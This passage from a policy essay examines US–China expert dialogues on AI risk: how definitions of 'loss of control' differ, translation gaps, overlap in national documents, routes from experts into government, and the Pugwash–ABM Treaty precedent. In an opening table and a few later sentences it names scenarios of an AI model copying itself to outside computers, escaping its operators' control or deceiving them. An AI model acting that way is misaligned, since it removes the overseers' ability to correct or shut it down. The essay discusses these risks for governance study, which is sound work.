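| A model copies itself to outside computers and its operators cannot stop it | Yes | Yes |
| A model keeps missing the goals its operators set, but they can switch it off | Probably not | Yes |
| Terrorists use an obedient model to learn how to make a nerve agent | No | Yes |

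The remedies differ accordingly. Someone worried about a model escaping its operators' control would study deception and ways of shutting systems down. Li's measures include tighter controls on who uses AI and for what. If officials from the two countries promised to tell each other about every loss of control, they could disagree about whether an incident was covered, even if each followed their own side's definition.

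Chinese leaders may use "loss of control" even more broadly. After Xi Jinping spoke of it at the World AI Conference, a contribution to DigiChina's *Forum* cited an essay in the Communist Party's top theory journal that seemed to favour a broad idea of human control, including preserving people's judgement and power. This is very different from the engineering problem that most Western safety researchers have in mind.

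"Existential risk" is another example. Many scholars use the term for human extinction or something comparably final. The American experts in the Brookings glossary count any event that would permanently harm a fifth of the world's population, or make half of its infrastructure or habitable land unusable, even temporarily. The scientists in Beijing warned of "existential risks" without giving a threshold. Fu Ying and others who take part in both dialogues therefore encounter the same phrase with different meanings.

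The glossaries reach only the shallowest level of common understanding, and perhaps not quite that, since two sets of definitions are not yet a shared vocabulary. Compiling them was still useful, because the two teams might not otherwise have noticed that they were using one term for different problems.

### One word for safety and security

In English, safety usually means protection against accidents, and security means protection against deliberate attack. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. The Chinese translation of the London statement, for example, uses *shengwu anquan* for both "biosafety", which keeps laboratories from releasing a pathogen by accident, and "biosecurity", which keeps pathogens from people who would misuse them.

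The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A biologist can usually tell from the context which is meant, but this is harder with AI, where the word may refer to keeping a model under human control, protecting it from hackers or stopping it from producing forbidden content. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank. When the academy tested AI models, it put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instead framed the risk as how much AI adds to what someone developing a weapon could already do with the internet.

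Experts from the two countries could therefore agree that models need testing for chemical dangers but have different tests in mind. A model that refuses every banned question might pass a content safety test but fail an American test if it helped a trained chemist through a series of innocent-looking steps.

The two versions of the London statement also differ in less predictable ways. The English text defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese translation defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working secretly for a government would arguably count under the English definition but not under the Chinese one. The closing appeal also differs, with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake in English and hundreds of billions of dollars and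 tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These numbers are rhetorical and the mismatch is probably a translation slip, but the definition of non-state actors would matter if governments ever based an agreement on the text.

### What the two countries write for readers at home

Siddiqui and colleagues took the example of hazardous chemicals from their comparison of 44 documents on AI, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They collected the documents in April 2024, mainly from a database of digital regulation and a report on AI safety in China by the consultancy Concordia AI. The documents included laws, standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, and papers by AI companies. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public. This makes the study a useful check on the dialogue statements, which participants write with foreign colleagues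 in the room.

Researchers who could read both languages read the documents line by line and extracted 430 quotations, which they sorted by risk and by approach to governance. Two of them then graded the overlap in each category as strong if most or all of the material showed agreement, moderate if there was some agreement but also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

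| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of interested parties |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
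| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries' documents overlap most on ordinary product quality. They overlap only moderately on the dangerous capabilities that most concern the scientists at IDAIS, and the amount varies considerably by capability. Both countries' documents mention biological and chemical weapons, although a Chinese standards committee deleted its reference from a later draft. The Chinese documents contain much less about AI that manipulates people's opinions, and also less about AI that copies itself or escapes control, the first danger on the Beijing list. Overall, the researchers found less agreement on governance than on risks, and expert documents seem to show the same pattern.

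Even a moderate grade for agreement can hide a practical disagreement. Documents from both countries allow for outside auditors, but the American companies promised independent testing as a good in itself, while the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba suggested a neutral third party for firms that cannot do the evaluation themselves.

The study has several weaknesses. The researchers settled disagreements through discussion and did not measure how often two coders independently agreed. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order, which his successor rescinded. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and signed the Venice statement. These ties would more likely bias the grading towards common ground, so they probably do not explain why the study found only modest overlap on extreme risks.

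Positions may have moved closer since 2024. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) summarises a study by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. The study found that the United States, China and several other powers were increasingly adopting complementary approaches to four extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation of information, and loss of human control. But "complementary" is a looser standard than a shared understanding, because two countries could meet it while working on different problems under the same heading.

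### Did the organisers invite people who already agreed?

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe are more likely to be invited to a dialogue on preventing one, and to accept. The lists of signatories give this objection some support. Of the 25 people listed for Beijing, 18 signed again in Venice. Eleven people signed all of the first three statements, including the two founders of the Safe AI Forum. The wider Singapore process partly overlaps with this group, since seven of the 14 members of its 2026 steering committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement.

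Haas would not worry much about the group's small size, since the ozone network was also small, and Cross would even count repeated attendance in the group's favour. The signatures show that experts from rival countries can reach a detailed agreement on AI, but not that such agreement is common or that officials would hear the same thing from other scientists.

It is also unclear how much the meetings contributed to any shared understanding. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rejects the assumption that nobody in China discusses the subject, and notes that many younger researchers in particular follow the debate on X and other international platforms. Some participants may have agreed before they met because they had read the same arguments. Asking participants for their views before and after a meeting would help separate the effect of the dialogue from the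 effect of who was invited.

### The four criteria applied

The experts partly meet Haas's criterion of shared principled beliefs. The scientists on both sides think preventing a catastrophe justifies slowing or restricting some AI development. They have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable or who should bear the burden of reducing it.

Some critics think the experts' agreement depends too much on shared values. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that the field grew out of communities such as effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They also argue that the moral convictions of people in the field have merged with their claims to knowledge. Ord, who helped found effective altruism, signed the Beijing statement. If members of the field believe in catastrophic risk partly because working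 on it gives them a moral purpose, their agreement is weaker evidence of that risk than it appears.

This objection is stronger against the Western signatories than against Fu Ying or Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, who came to the subject through diplomacy and public policy. Under Haas's test, experts can share values as long as they would drop their demands if the findings went against them. The scientists have changed their emphasis from meeting to meeting but have not yet withdrawn a red line because of contrary evidence, so nobody can say whether they would.

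It is also unclear whose values the shared phrases express. Dong Ting, a researcher at the Tsinghua center, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) that countries compete to define the risk. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models puts Silicon Valley at the centre, while the Chinese description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. The Venice signatories adopted almost the same phrase as the Chinese one. They may have meant only that everyone benefits when AI is safe, but a Chinese diplomat could quote them to support a larger claim about who should make the rules.

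Scientists from both countries also share some causal beliefs, more so about misuse than about loss of control. By 2026, they could point to observed cyberattacks and to controlled studies in which AI helped people write virology protocols. They did not need to agree on whether machines will ever surpass human beings, which AI researchers dispute. In the Tsinghua center's June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Lu Chuanying cites the disagreement between two prominent researchers, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, over whether large models can lead to artificial general intelligence. Lu adds that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use that concept, though it was central to the Beijing and Venice meetings.

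Some Chinese signatories evidently believe what they signed. In an interview published by Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, Xue Lan named loss of control as the most concerning of three kinds of AI risk. But the wider profession may not agree. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest thing AI has to a common scientific assessment, yet its 2026 edition carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it or of the governments that supported it.

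On the extreme risks, the experts do not yet meet the criterion of shared notions of validity. AI scientists have common habits of experiment and publication, but no accepted test of whether a model is dangerous, so they have no agreed way to settle a disagreement about one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls AI evaluation an immature field and reports persistent gaps between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. Its contributors at least agree on what is wrong with the tests.

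Dong contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and radiation anyone can measure, and with climate change, for which the indicators are increasingly solid. The ozone scientists' hypothesis was also easier to test, because instruments could eventually show whether the quantity of a gas was falling. Nobody can measure an "undue" increase in an AI system's power in that way. The London forecast is easier to check because it has a deadline of April 2027, but experts would still have to agree on what counts as a state-level cyberattack capability.

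The IDAIS scientists clearly meet the last criterion, a common policy enterprise. They have recommended measures at meeting after meeting and presented them to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. The security specialists meet it less fully. Xiao Qian, a participant and the Tsinghua center's deputy director, writes in the report by Xiao and colleagues that many experts on both sides "share similar concerns" about where AI is heading. But the specialists' glossaries contain no joint recommendations. Even on nuclear weapons, where the two presidents had already agreed on human control, Sun Chenghao of the same center considers a complete ban on AI in command systems unrealistic and says the two sides still have to identify red lines they can both accept.

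Dong goes further and considers a unified framework for governing AI risk neither achievable nor necessary, preferring to let different national models be judged by their results. Experts who hold that view could still help their governments open talks or understand each other's terms, but they would have little reason to press for a common rule.

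## How ideas get from unofficial meetings into government

Experts who agree still have to reach the officials who make decisions, and those officials have to act on what they hear. *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) describes this as a kind of evolution in which experts come up with a policy (innovation), it spreads to other countries (diffusion), governments choose it over the alternatives (selection), and institutions keep it in use (persistence).

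### The four stages applied to an AI proposal

At the innovation stage, somebody has to turn a concern into a measure that a government could adopt. For the proposal that developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, this means specifying which models need testing, who tests them and what happens when one fails. This work can happen outside any dialogue. When Guest and colleagues listed pre-release testing in 2023 among the measures that dialogues might discuss, they took it from proposals that others in AI governance had already published.

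Diffusion requires experts in the second country to take up the proposal and defend it at home as good for their own country. Dalia Dassa Kaye calls this filtering, or making others' ideas your own, in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, a Clingendael Institute study of dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. A Chinese scientist who presented pre-release testing as something the Americans wanted would probably not persuade many people at home.

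Selection is harder, because officials must prefer the proposal to other options, such as leaving the tests to companies, and accept its drawbacks. Adler and Haas cite the political scientist Oran Young's distinction between two kinds of bargaining. While people are still exploring a problem, they can look for arrangements that benefit everyone. Once governments negotiate over who bears the burdens, one side's gain tends to be the other's loss. Track II groups mostly explore problems, so their agreement is a poor guide to how a negotiation would go. They probably have the most influence early, since Dunlop finds that experts matter most when a policy is still being designed and the problem is new.

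The policy will persist only if some agency has the staff, the budget and a duty to go on testing after the officials who chose the policy leave. The experts may no longer be needed. Cross notes that the specialists who brought services into trade negotiations lost influence once governments accepted their idea. The official US–China channel on AI that opened in Geneva in May 2024 had no such agency to sustain it. According to the Asia Society's 2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the American side, and neither the channel nor the State Department post attached to it survived the change of president.

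### Five routes into government

The simplest route is for participants to brief officials after a meeting. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, interviewed organisers, participants and policymakers for its account of how Track II works. It reports that both sides generally expect each other to brief their governments, even when no official has attended. Former officials do much of this briefing informally. Peter Jones directs a set of South Asian dialogues with about 70 participants. According to the University of Ottawa's *Dialogue amidst conflict*, many of them once held power, and their successors still listen to them. A briefing can reach a decision-maker within days, but it seldom leaves a public record, so researchers find its influence hard to trace.

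Participants can also take government jobs, and then they no longer have to persuade someone else to listen. Yaqi Li's prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), gives the example of Jade Leung, who went from an Oxford research centre to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute. The route looks less secure in Washington. According to the Asia Society, the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the US government's main AI testing centre in April 2026, after four days, because he had worked for Anthropic. People also move in the other direction. Sarah Beran, formerly of the National Security Council, is about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

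Some advisers attend both unofficial dialogues and government meetings. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who signed the scientists' statement on red lines, also chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Someone in that position can raise a foreign colleague's argument with Chinese officials without waiting for an invitation. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such an adviser learned a view at a dialogue or already held it.

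Standards bodies offer a slower route that may have longer-lasting effects. If the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a definition of "loss of control", companies and agencies might use it for years. Yaqi Li considers the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terms, but finds no mechanism for bringing its definitions into NIST's work. Li proposes that Track II groups have designated contacts at NIST and at TC260, the Chinese committee for cybersecurity standards. So far, definitions seem to have passed mostly from official bodies to Track II groups. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams both took some of their definitions partly from official documents, including, on the Chinese side, a TC260 governance framework.

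Officials can also use a dialogue to float proposals, which one person interviewed by Founders Pledge called "trial balloons". Officials suggest an idea to participants, who raise it informally and report how the other side reacts. If the reaction is good, diplomats can bring the idea into official talks, and if it is bad, they have no offer to withdraw. Governments have used unofficial meetings this way even with people they publicly refused to meet. Jones recounts in Global Brief that the earliest contacts between influential Israelis and Palestinians took place in Track II, when Israeli law forbade citizens to meet anyone affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization.

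### Who has to listen in Washington and Beijing

An idea about frontier AI has to reach several offices in each capital. The table draws on the Asia Society's briefing.

| Task | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
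| Regulating AI services | No agency clearly in charge of frontier models | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Judging security threats | National Security Agency; National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the military |
| Leading talks with the other country | State Department and National Security Council in 2024; Treasury in 2026 | Foreign Ministry in 2024; Vice-Premier He Lifeng in 2026 |

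The briefing calls the main problem in both countries an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about testing models often have no power to make decisions, and decision-makers often know little about testing.

In Washington, CAISI is the obvious place to take a proposal about pre-release testing, since five leading companies let it evaluate their models. But the companies cooperate voluntarily, and CAISI cannot stop a release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order that month set up a separate process, led by security agencies, to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities. That process uses a classified benchmark, so academics at a dialogue could suggest a threshold but would probably never learn whether anyone had used it.

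Experts can also lose their way into the American government when responsibility for AI moves between departments. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department as the American participants in Geneva. By September 2026, China Daily reported, AI had become part of trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An expert who had spent years building contacts at the State Department would have needed to start again with Bessent's small staff, in a department that has not traditionally dealt with AI.

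Ideas reach the Chinese government by a shorter route, but they tend to enter through a weak ministry. The Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including those at the Tsinghua institute where Xue Lan is founding dean and Fu Ying honorary dean. The ministry lacks the rank and the technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI. The Cyberspace Administration has more power and better access to top leaders, because it answers to a party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, holds a position. Five Chinese bodies besides the Foreign Ministry attended the Geneva talks, including the Cyberspace Administration and the main economic planning agency, so at least some of the powerful agencies have heard American officials directly.

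Founders Pledge argues that a centralised state may be easier to influence in one respect, because a top leader who is persuaded of an idea can override opposition lower down. It bases this on research about the Soviet Union and says that how far the comparison applies to China is a major uncertainty.

Chinese scholars describe ideas moving both to and from government. In Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), Wang Yiwei of Renmin University says that such dialogues convey assessments and feasible proposals to "decision-making departments". In the same article, trade researcher Zhou Mi says that they help people understand the consensus the two presidents have already reached. On Zhou's account, experts help carry out policy that the presidents have settled.

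### Separate professional worlds?

Yaqi Li's China Focus essay offers another explanation for why ideas from Track II dialogues have difficulty reaching the US government. Li argues that the researchers who attend the dialogues and the people who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional circles. Foundations that care about AI safety fund the dialogues. The think tanks that shape policy get their money from government contracts and donors close to the defence industry, and they mostly want the United States to stay ahead of China.

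The two groups are only partly separate. KPBS reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a mainstream Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, runs its own Track II dialogues. RAND, which does much of its research for the US military, has been involved in dialogues on risks in space and has published a study of what Track II could do for US–China relations. American leaders of the main AI dialogues have included a retired general, a former under secretary of defense and a former director of national intelligence. The essay acknowledges that the two groups share some personnel, and elsewhere describes the scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety as the people who advise their governments on AI.

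Even so, former officials may have little access to the people now in office. Colin Kahl and Beran both served under Biden, Founders Pledge observes a slight liberal bias in some dialogues, and participants have complained that the Trump administration is less engaged. This lack of access may therefore be due as much to party as to profession. Party cannot explain all of it, because the Asia Society says that US officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community at international meetings, including the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when Biden was president.

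Li wants American officials to regard Track II as "intelligence, not concession". Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials made a similar case for official talks in July 2026, saying that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument might well get Track II participants more meetings with officials who see AI as a contest, but those officials would be listening for facts about China and might have little interest in a remedy that both sides could adopt.

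### The military talks of 2022 and 2023

After China suspended military talks in August 2022, the American government said publicly that it wanted to resume them. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, went to Beijing in June 2023, but Finkelstein (2023), a specialist on the Chinese military at the research organisation CNA, noted that the visit brought no progress on military channels. On 12 July the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, met the Pentagon's top official for Asia, Ely Ratner. The Washington Times (2023) described this rare meeting as a possible opening after China had turned down American requests for months.

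According to Beran in KPBS, American officials also floated ideas in Track II about the topics and the rank of the participants before formally negotiating them. Beran does not name the dialogues or say how the Chinese participants responded.

By late October 2023, the two militaries appeared to be resuming contact, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and U.S. appear to restart military talks* (2023). Biden and Xi confirmed it at their summit in California the following month. The first formal in-person meeting after the summit was held at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024 (Kuramitsu, 2024, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*). These policy talks had last been held in September 2021 (U.S. Air Force, *Pentagon officials host Chinese counterparts for high level talks*). Talks on dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft followed in Hawaii in April,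 the first in nearly two years according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume* (2024).

The experts in this case were messengers for a government, carrying what officials already wanted to say. Beran and her colleagues had decided that the talks should resume, and the dialogues helped them find out on what terms. Experts are the source of an idea when officials adopt something they had not previously wanted or thought of. An American participant might have suggested something better about rank or topics, which would make the experts a source for that detail, but Beran does not mention such a suggestion. Jack Shanahan comes closer to treating experts as a source when he credits them with making possible the 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons.

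Experts can carry messages for the Chinese government too. In 2020 parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker who worked at the Defense Department at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised this fear through Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues. By this account, the warning reached the Pentagon's leaders, who responded by telephoning their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. The account comes from one anonymous person.

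Experts who tried to supply ideas on the same subject had less success. USIP's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication* describes years of detailed Track 1.5 and Track II work on US–China military crises. Participants simulated crises to learn what makes them escalate, and looked for procedures to make them less severe. Official talks on crisis communication made very little progress over the same period. The comparison is not quite fair, because reopening a channel is easier for two militaries than agreeing how to behave in a crisis. But the experts had reached their governments on military matters before, so lack of access is unlikely to be the only reason their proposals stalled.

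### If the dialogue had not existed

One way to judge how much a dialogue contributed is to ask what would have happened to the idea without the dialogue. If nobody had held a Track II meeting between August 2022 and November 2023, the idea of resuming military talks would certainly have survived, because American officials were proposing it to China anyway, and they could have discussed the details with the Chinese ambassador.

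The timing would probably not have changed much either. According to a commentary on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, military talks resumed mainly because both leaders wanted to stabilise relations after a difficult year. Their summit also gave officials a deadline. Without Track II, the Americans would have had to make their first suggestions about rank and topics through official channels, where a refusal would have been more embarrassing. This might have slowed the negotiation or narrowed the first agenda, but nobody can say by how much.

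The same exercise is useful for ideas that do seem to come from experts. Henry Kissinger went to several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s. Through that network he was invited to Prague, where he learned in 1967 that Soviet leaders feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Two years later, as national security adviser, he was in a position to pursue one. Founders Pledge would have reason to claim this as a success for Track II, but it doesn't. It thinks Kissinger could have reached the idea from his knowledge of European history, and that any national security adviser might have seen the opportunity once China and the Soviet Union fell out.

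The proposal to test AI models before release would also exist without the scientists' dialogues, because it was already in print, but there would be no version with both Chinese and Western signatures. Such a version could matter to an official who likes the policy but fears that the rival country would never accept it. Guest and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing a statement after a dialogue, since governments and companies on both sides may hold back from safety measures if they think the other side will not reciprocate.

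The paired definitions in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary depend more on the dialogue, because somebody had to bring the two teams together to write them. So far, they have had little visible effect on government.

### What funders and organisers recommend

Founders Pledge has made or advised on grants to several dialogues, including $100,000 for the Brookings talks on AI, and offers advice on making dialogues more effective. Guest and colleagues also offer such advice, written for organisers who want to bring AI scientists together.

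Founders Pledge wants every organiser to have a plan for passing ideas to policymakers, such as private briefings or trips to Washington. It advises against funding any dialogue completely cut off from policymaking. It looks for organisers who can attract former officials or even friends of current decision-makers, and suggests including people on the political right so that the work survives a change of administration. It favours multi-year funding because participants may need to exchange information and build trust before working on solutions. A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Founders Pledge defends spending some of that on good hotels and business-class flights, arguing that the frankest conversations happen at the bar and that senior people expect this standard of travel.

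Guest and colleagues envisage a dialogue mainly among people with a technical background. They put more weight on the quality of the discussion, and recommend that participants work together on technical questions and avoid anything that feels like a negotiation. They also want participants to understand how little influence some of their colleagues have at home. Otherwise a scientist may feel betrayed when a colleague's company or university does the opposite of what that colleague argued for. Both accounts warn organisers against appearing to conduct foreign policy themselves. Founders Pledge advises keeping governments informed, partly because the Logan Act, a US law of 1799, makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime.

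The evidence behind this advice is thin, and both accounts more or less acknowledge this. Guest and colleagues found three comparable cases through a search they describe as non-systematic: the Pugwash Conferences, a 1975 conference on genetic engineering and a recent series of workshops on AI ethics. They also relied on their own judgement and on two Track II handbooks, which deal mainly with violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country. They say they had limited experience with AI safety dialogues.

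Founders Pledge draws on interviews and historical studies, and says it has only partly validated its theories of how dialogues work. It also warns that self-promotion makes some claims of past success hard to evaluate. Many of its interviewees organise or take part in dialogues, so they have reasons to view dialogues favourably. The two accounts are also not fully independent, because Founders Pledge thanks Oliver Guest for help with its report.

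One of the few statistics available is Tobias Böhmelt's finding that combining official and unofficial mediation of conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. Founders Pledge cites this result but treats it as weak evidence, because the conflicts that attracted both kinds of mediation may have differed from the rest. For instance, governments that are ready to settle are probably more willing to let private citizens meet, and might have settled without those meetings.

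## The Pugwash conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The strongest historical case for the third premise, that experts can change what a government wants, comes from the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each agreed not to defend its whole territory against the other's nuclear missiles. In 1967 the Soviet premier had dismissed the idea. American scientists had been making the case for it to Soviet colleagues since 1964, at the Pugwash Conferences and at smaller meetings that grew out of them. If those conversations helped change Soviet policy, unofficial talks contributed to a binding rule on a major weapon, the heaviest grade of policy shift.

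### The conferences

Pugwash began as a response to the hydrogen bomb. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific was much larger than expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. One of the crew died. The following year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto urging scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 on Cyrus Eaton's estate in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The scientists set out to influence governments, keep in touch with one another and educate the public, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018).

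A standing committee chose the participants, who came as individuals. They talked in private for three to five days and then published a statement. By 1962 the annual conference had 175 participants, too many for the kind of conversation that changes minds. Much of the persuasion over missile defence seems to have happened in smaller settings, including the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, which began as an offshoot of Pugwash. Bernd Kubbig (1998), using sources that nobody had systematically evaluated before, finds that Pugwash was a significant forum for communication but had limitations.

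Governments at first considered the conferences politically unreliable but later found them useful. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash for many years, described it in 1967 as a channel "through which ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially". By then senior policymakers were attending more often, so some meetings were closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

### Why a shield might make both sides less safe

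An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor that destroys an incoming missile or its warhead. The American scientists disagreed, for two reasons, with the seemingly obvious idea that a country is safer with interceptors than without them.

They expected defences to speed up the arms race. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads that can reach the other, and the first builds 200 interceptors. Planners in the second country cannot know how well the interceptors will work, so to be safe they assume that each one will destroy a warhead, and they add 200 warheads to compensate. If war comes and only half the interceptors hit, the first country stops 100 of the 1,200 warheads, and 1,100 land on it instead of the 1,000 that would have landed if it had built no defence. Both countries have spent money on the additional weapons, and the second will probably want interceptors of its own.

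The scientists also expected defences to make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose that a surprise attack by either country would destroy 850 of the other's 1,000 warheads on the ground. Without defences, the victim could still fire back the remaining 150, which should deter an attack. An attacker with 200 interceptors might hope to stop all 150, but those interceptors would do little against a first strike with all 1,000 warheads. Each country would therefore have a reason to shoot first in a crisis, and would know that the other did too.

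The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favours missile defence, disputes this argument. It cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms races express political conflict and do not follow mechanically from one side's reaction to the other. It also objects that the treaty gave the Soviet Union a "free ride" to strike American territory. The Soviet stock of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972 even though neither side could build a large defence, which gives the critics some support. It might have grown faster without the treaty, but there is little sign of that. This dispute matters for judging whether any influence the scientists had was beneficial, but it does not settle whether they had any.

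### From Massachusetts to Moscow

The idea took shape in the United States, where Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a seminar on arms control around 1960. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists among the participants the economist Thomas Schelling and three future national security advisers, McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow and Henry Kissinger. Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, also took part.

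The physicist Frank von Hippel recounts in *Arms control physics* that in 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would fail against a determined adversary and would stimulate an arms race, and proposed a treaty. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January, but had become more sympathetic later that year after several informal meetings with Americans.

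Soviet leaders took longer to accept the case for limiting missile defences. Their armed forces still planned to strike first if an American attack looked imminent, so they had little reason to worry that defences reward striking first. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and urged him to accept limits on missile defences. Kosygin refused, saying that defence was moral and attack was not.

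At a Pugwash conference the same year, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them. Political leaders in Moscow learned of their disagreement. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Soviet-American study group that December. In mid-1968 the Soviet government announced it was ready to discuss limiting both offensive and defensive missiles. It then invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and the talks did not start until November 1969.

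President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972, together with an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. Two years later the two countries reduced this to one site each. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

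### Adler's account

Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributes the treaty to a national epistemic community. In his account, American experts developed the theory of arms control, and the US government chose it as the basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union. The theory also spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote it into the treaty. Leaders on both sides faced uncertainty in Haas's narrow sense, because nobody had fought a nuclear war they could learn from and they had to depend on theories and models.

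On this view Track II helped the idea to spread, but the idea came from elsewhere and needed support in Washington before it could become a treaty. Soviet scientists who had won over their own leaders would have achieved little if the Americans had refused to limit their own defences. For Track II on AI, Adler's case suggests looking first at whether either side's experts have persuaded their own government, whereas claims for such dialogue usually start with what happens when the two sides meet.

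Adler also finds that the American community consisted of several factions with enough common ground to oppose the same intellectual and political rivals. For instance, a scientist who hoped to abolish nuclear weapons and a strategist who wanted to make deterrence more reliable could both oppose missile defence. Cross hypothesises that more cohesive communities have more influence, but the American case suggests that limited cohesion can be enough. The factions had to agree on a policy and on roughly why it would work, but could disagree about their ultimate goals.

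The government that adopted the idea also had mixed motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating: to disarm, to make war less likely by stabilising the balance between the two sides, and to gain an advantage over the rival. It argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM negotiations. So even on the American side, the experts' reasoning about stability was only part of the motivation.

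The experts' theory also lost influence over policy. James Cameron, a historian of the treaty, describes Schelling complaining in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s and lost sight of stability. The treaty was still in force, so the rule lasted longer than the consensus about its purpose.

### Process tracing

Adler explains where the idea came from, but not how much the unofficial meetings contributed to the Soviet decision. Statistics cannot settle this, because there was only one ABM Treaty. Political scientists use process tracing for such questions. They divide a causal claim into steps, work out what evidence each step should have left, and look for it.

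In a hoop test, researchers look for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. The claim that Pugwash changed Soviet leaders' minds would fail if those leaders had favoured limits before any Soviet scientist heard the American argument. Passing the test would not prove the claim. Researchers use a smoking-gun test to look for evidence that would come close to proving it, such as the minutes of a meeting at which Brezhnev gave a scientist's warning as his reason for accepting limits. Failing to find such evidence may do little to weaken the claim.

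Failing to find a record that scientists briefed Brezhnev is weak evidence that they did not, unless such records usually survive and are open to researchers. Suppose a historian thinks there is an even chance that scientists briefed him, and a 10 per cent chance that a record of any such briefing would be available. An unsuccessful search should then lower the historian's estimate only from 50 to about 47 per cent. If the chance of an available record were 90 per cent, the same search should lower the estimate to about 9 per cent.

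The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who later wrote the main study of the case, had worked in the Soviet archives and said they held less than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's notes on a conversation with him (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). Rubinson (2019) adds in *Pugwash literature review* that research is also harder because the meetings were private and the organisation's structure was complex.

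The table breaks the case for Pugwash into six claims and grades the evidence for each.

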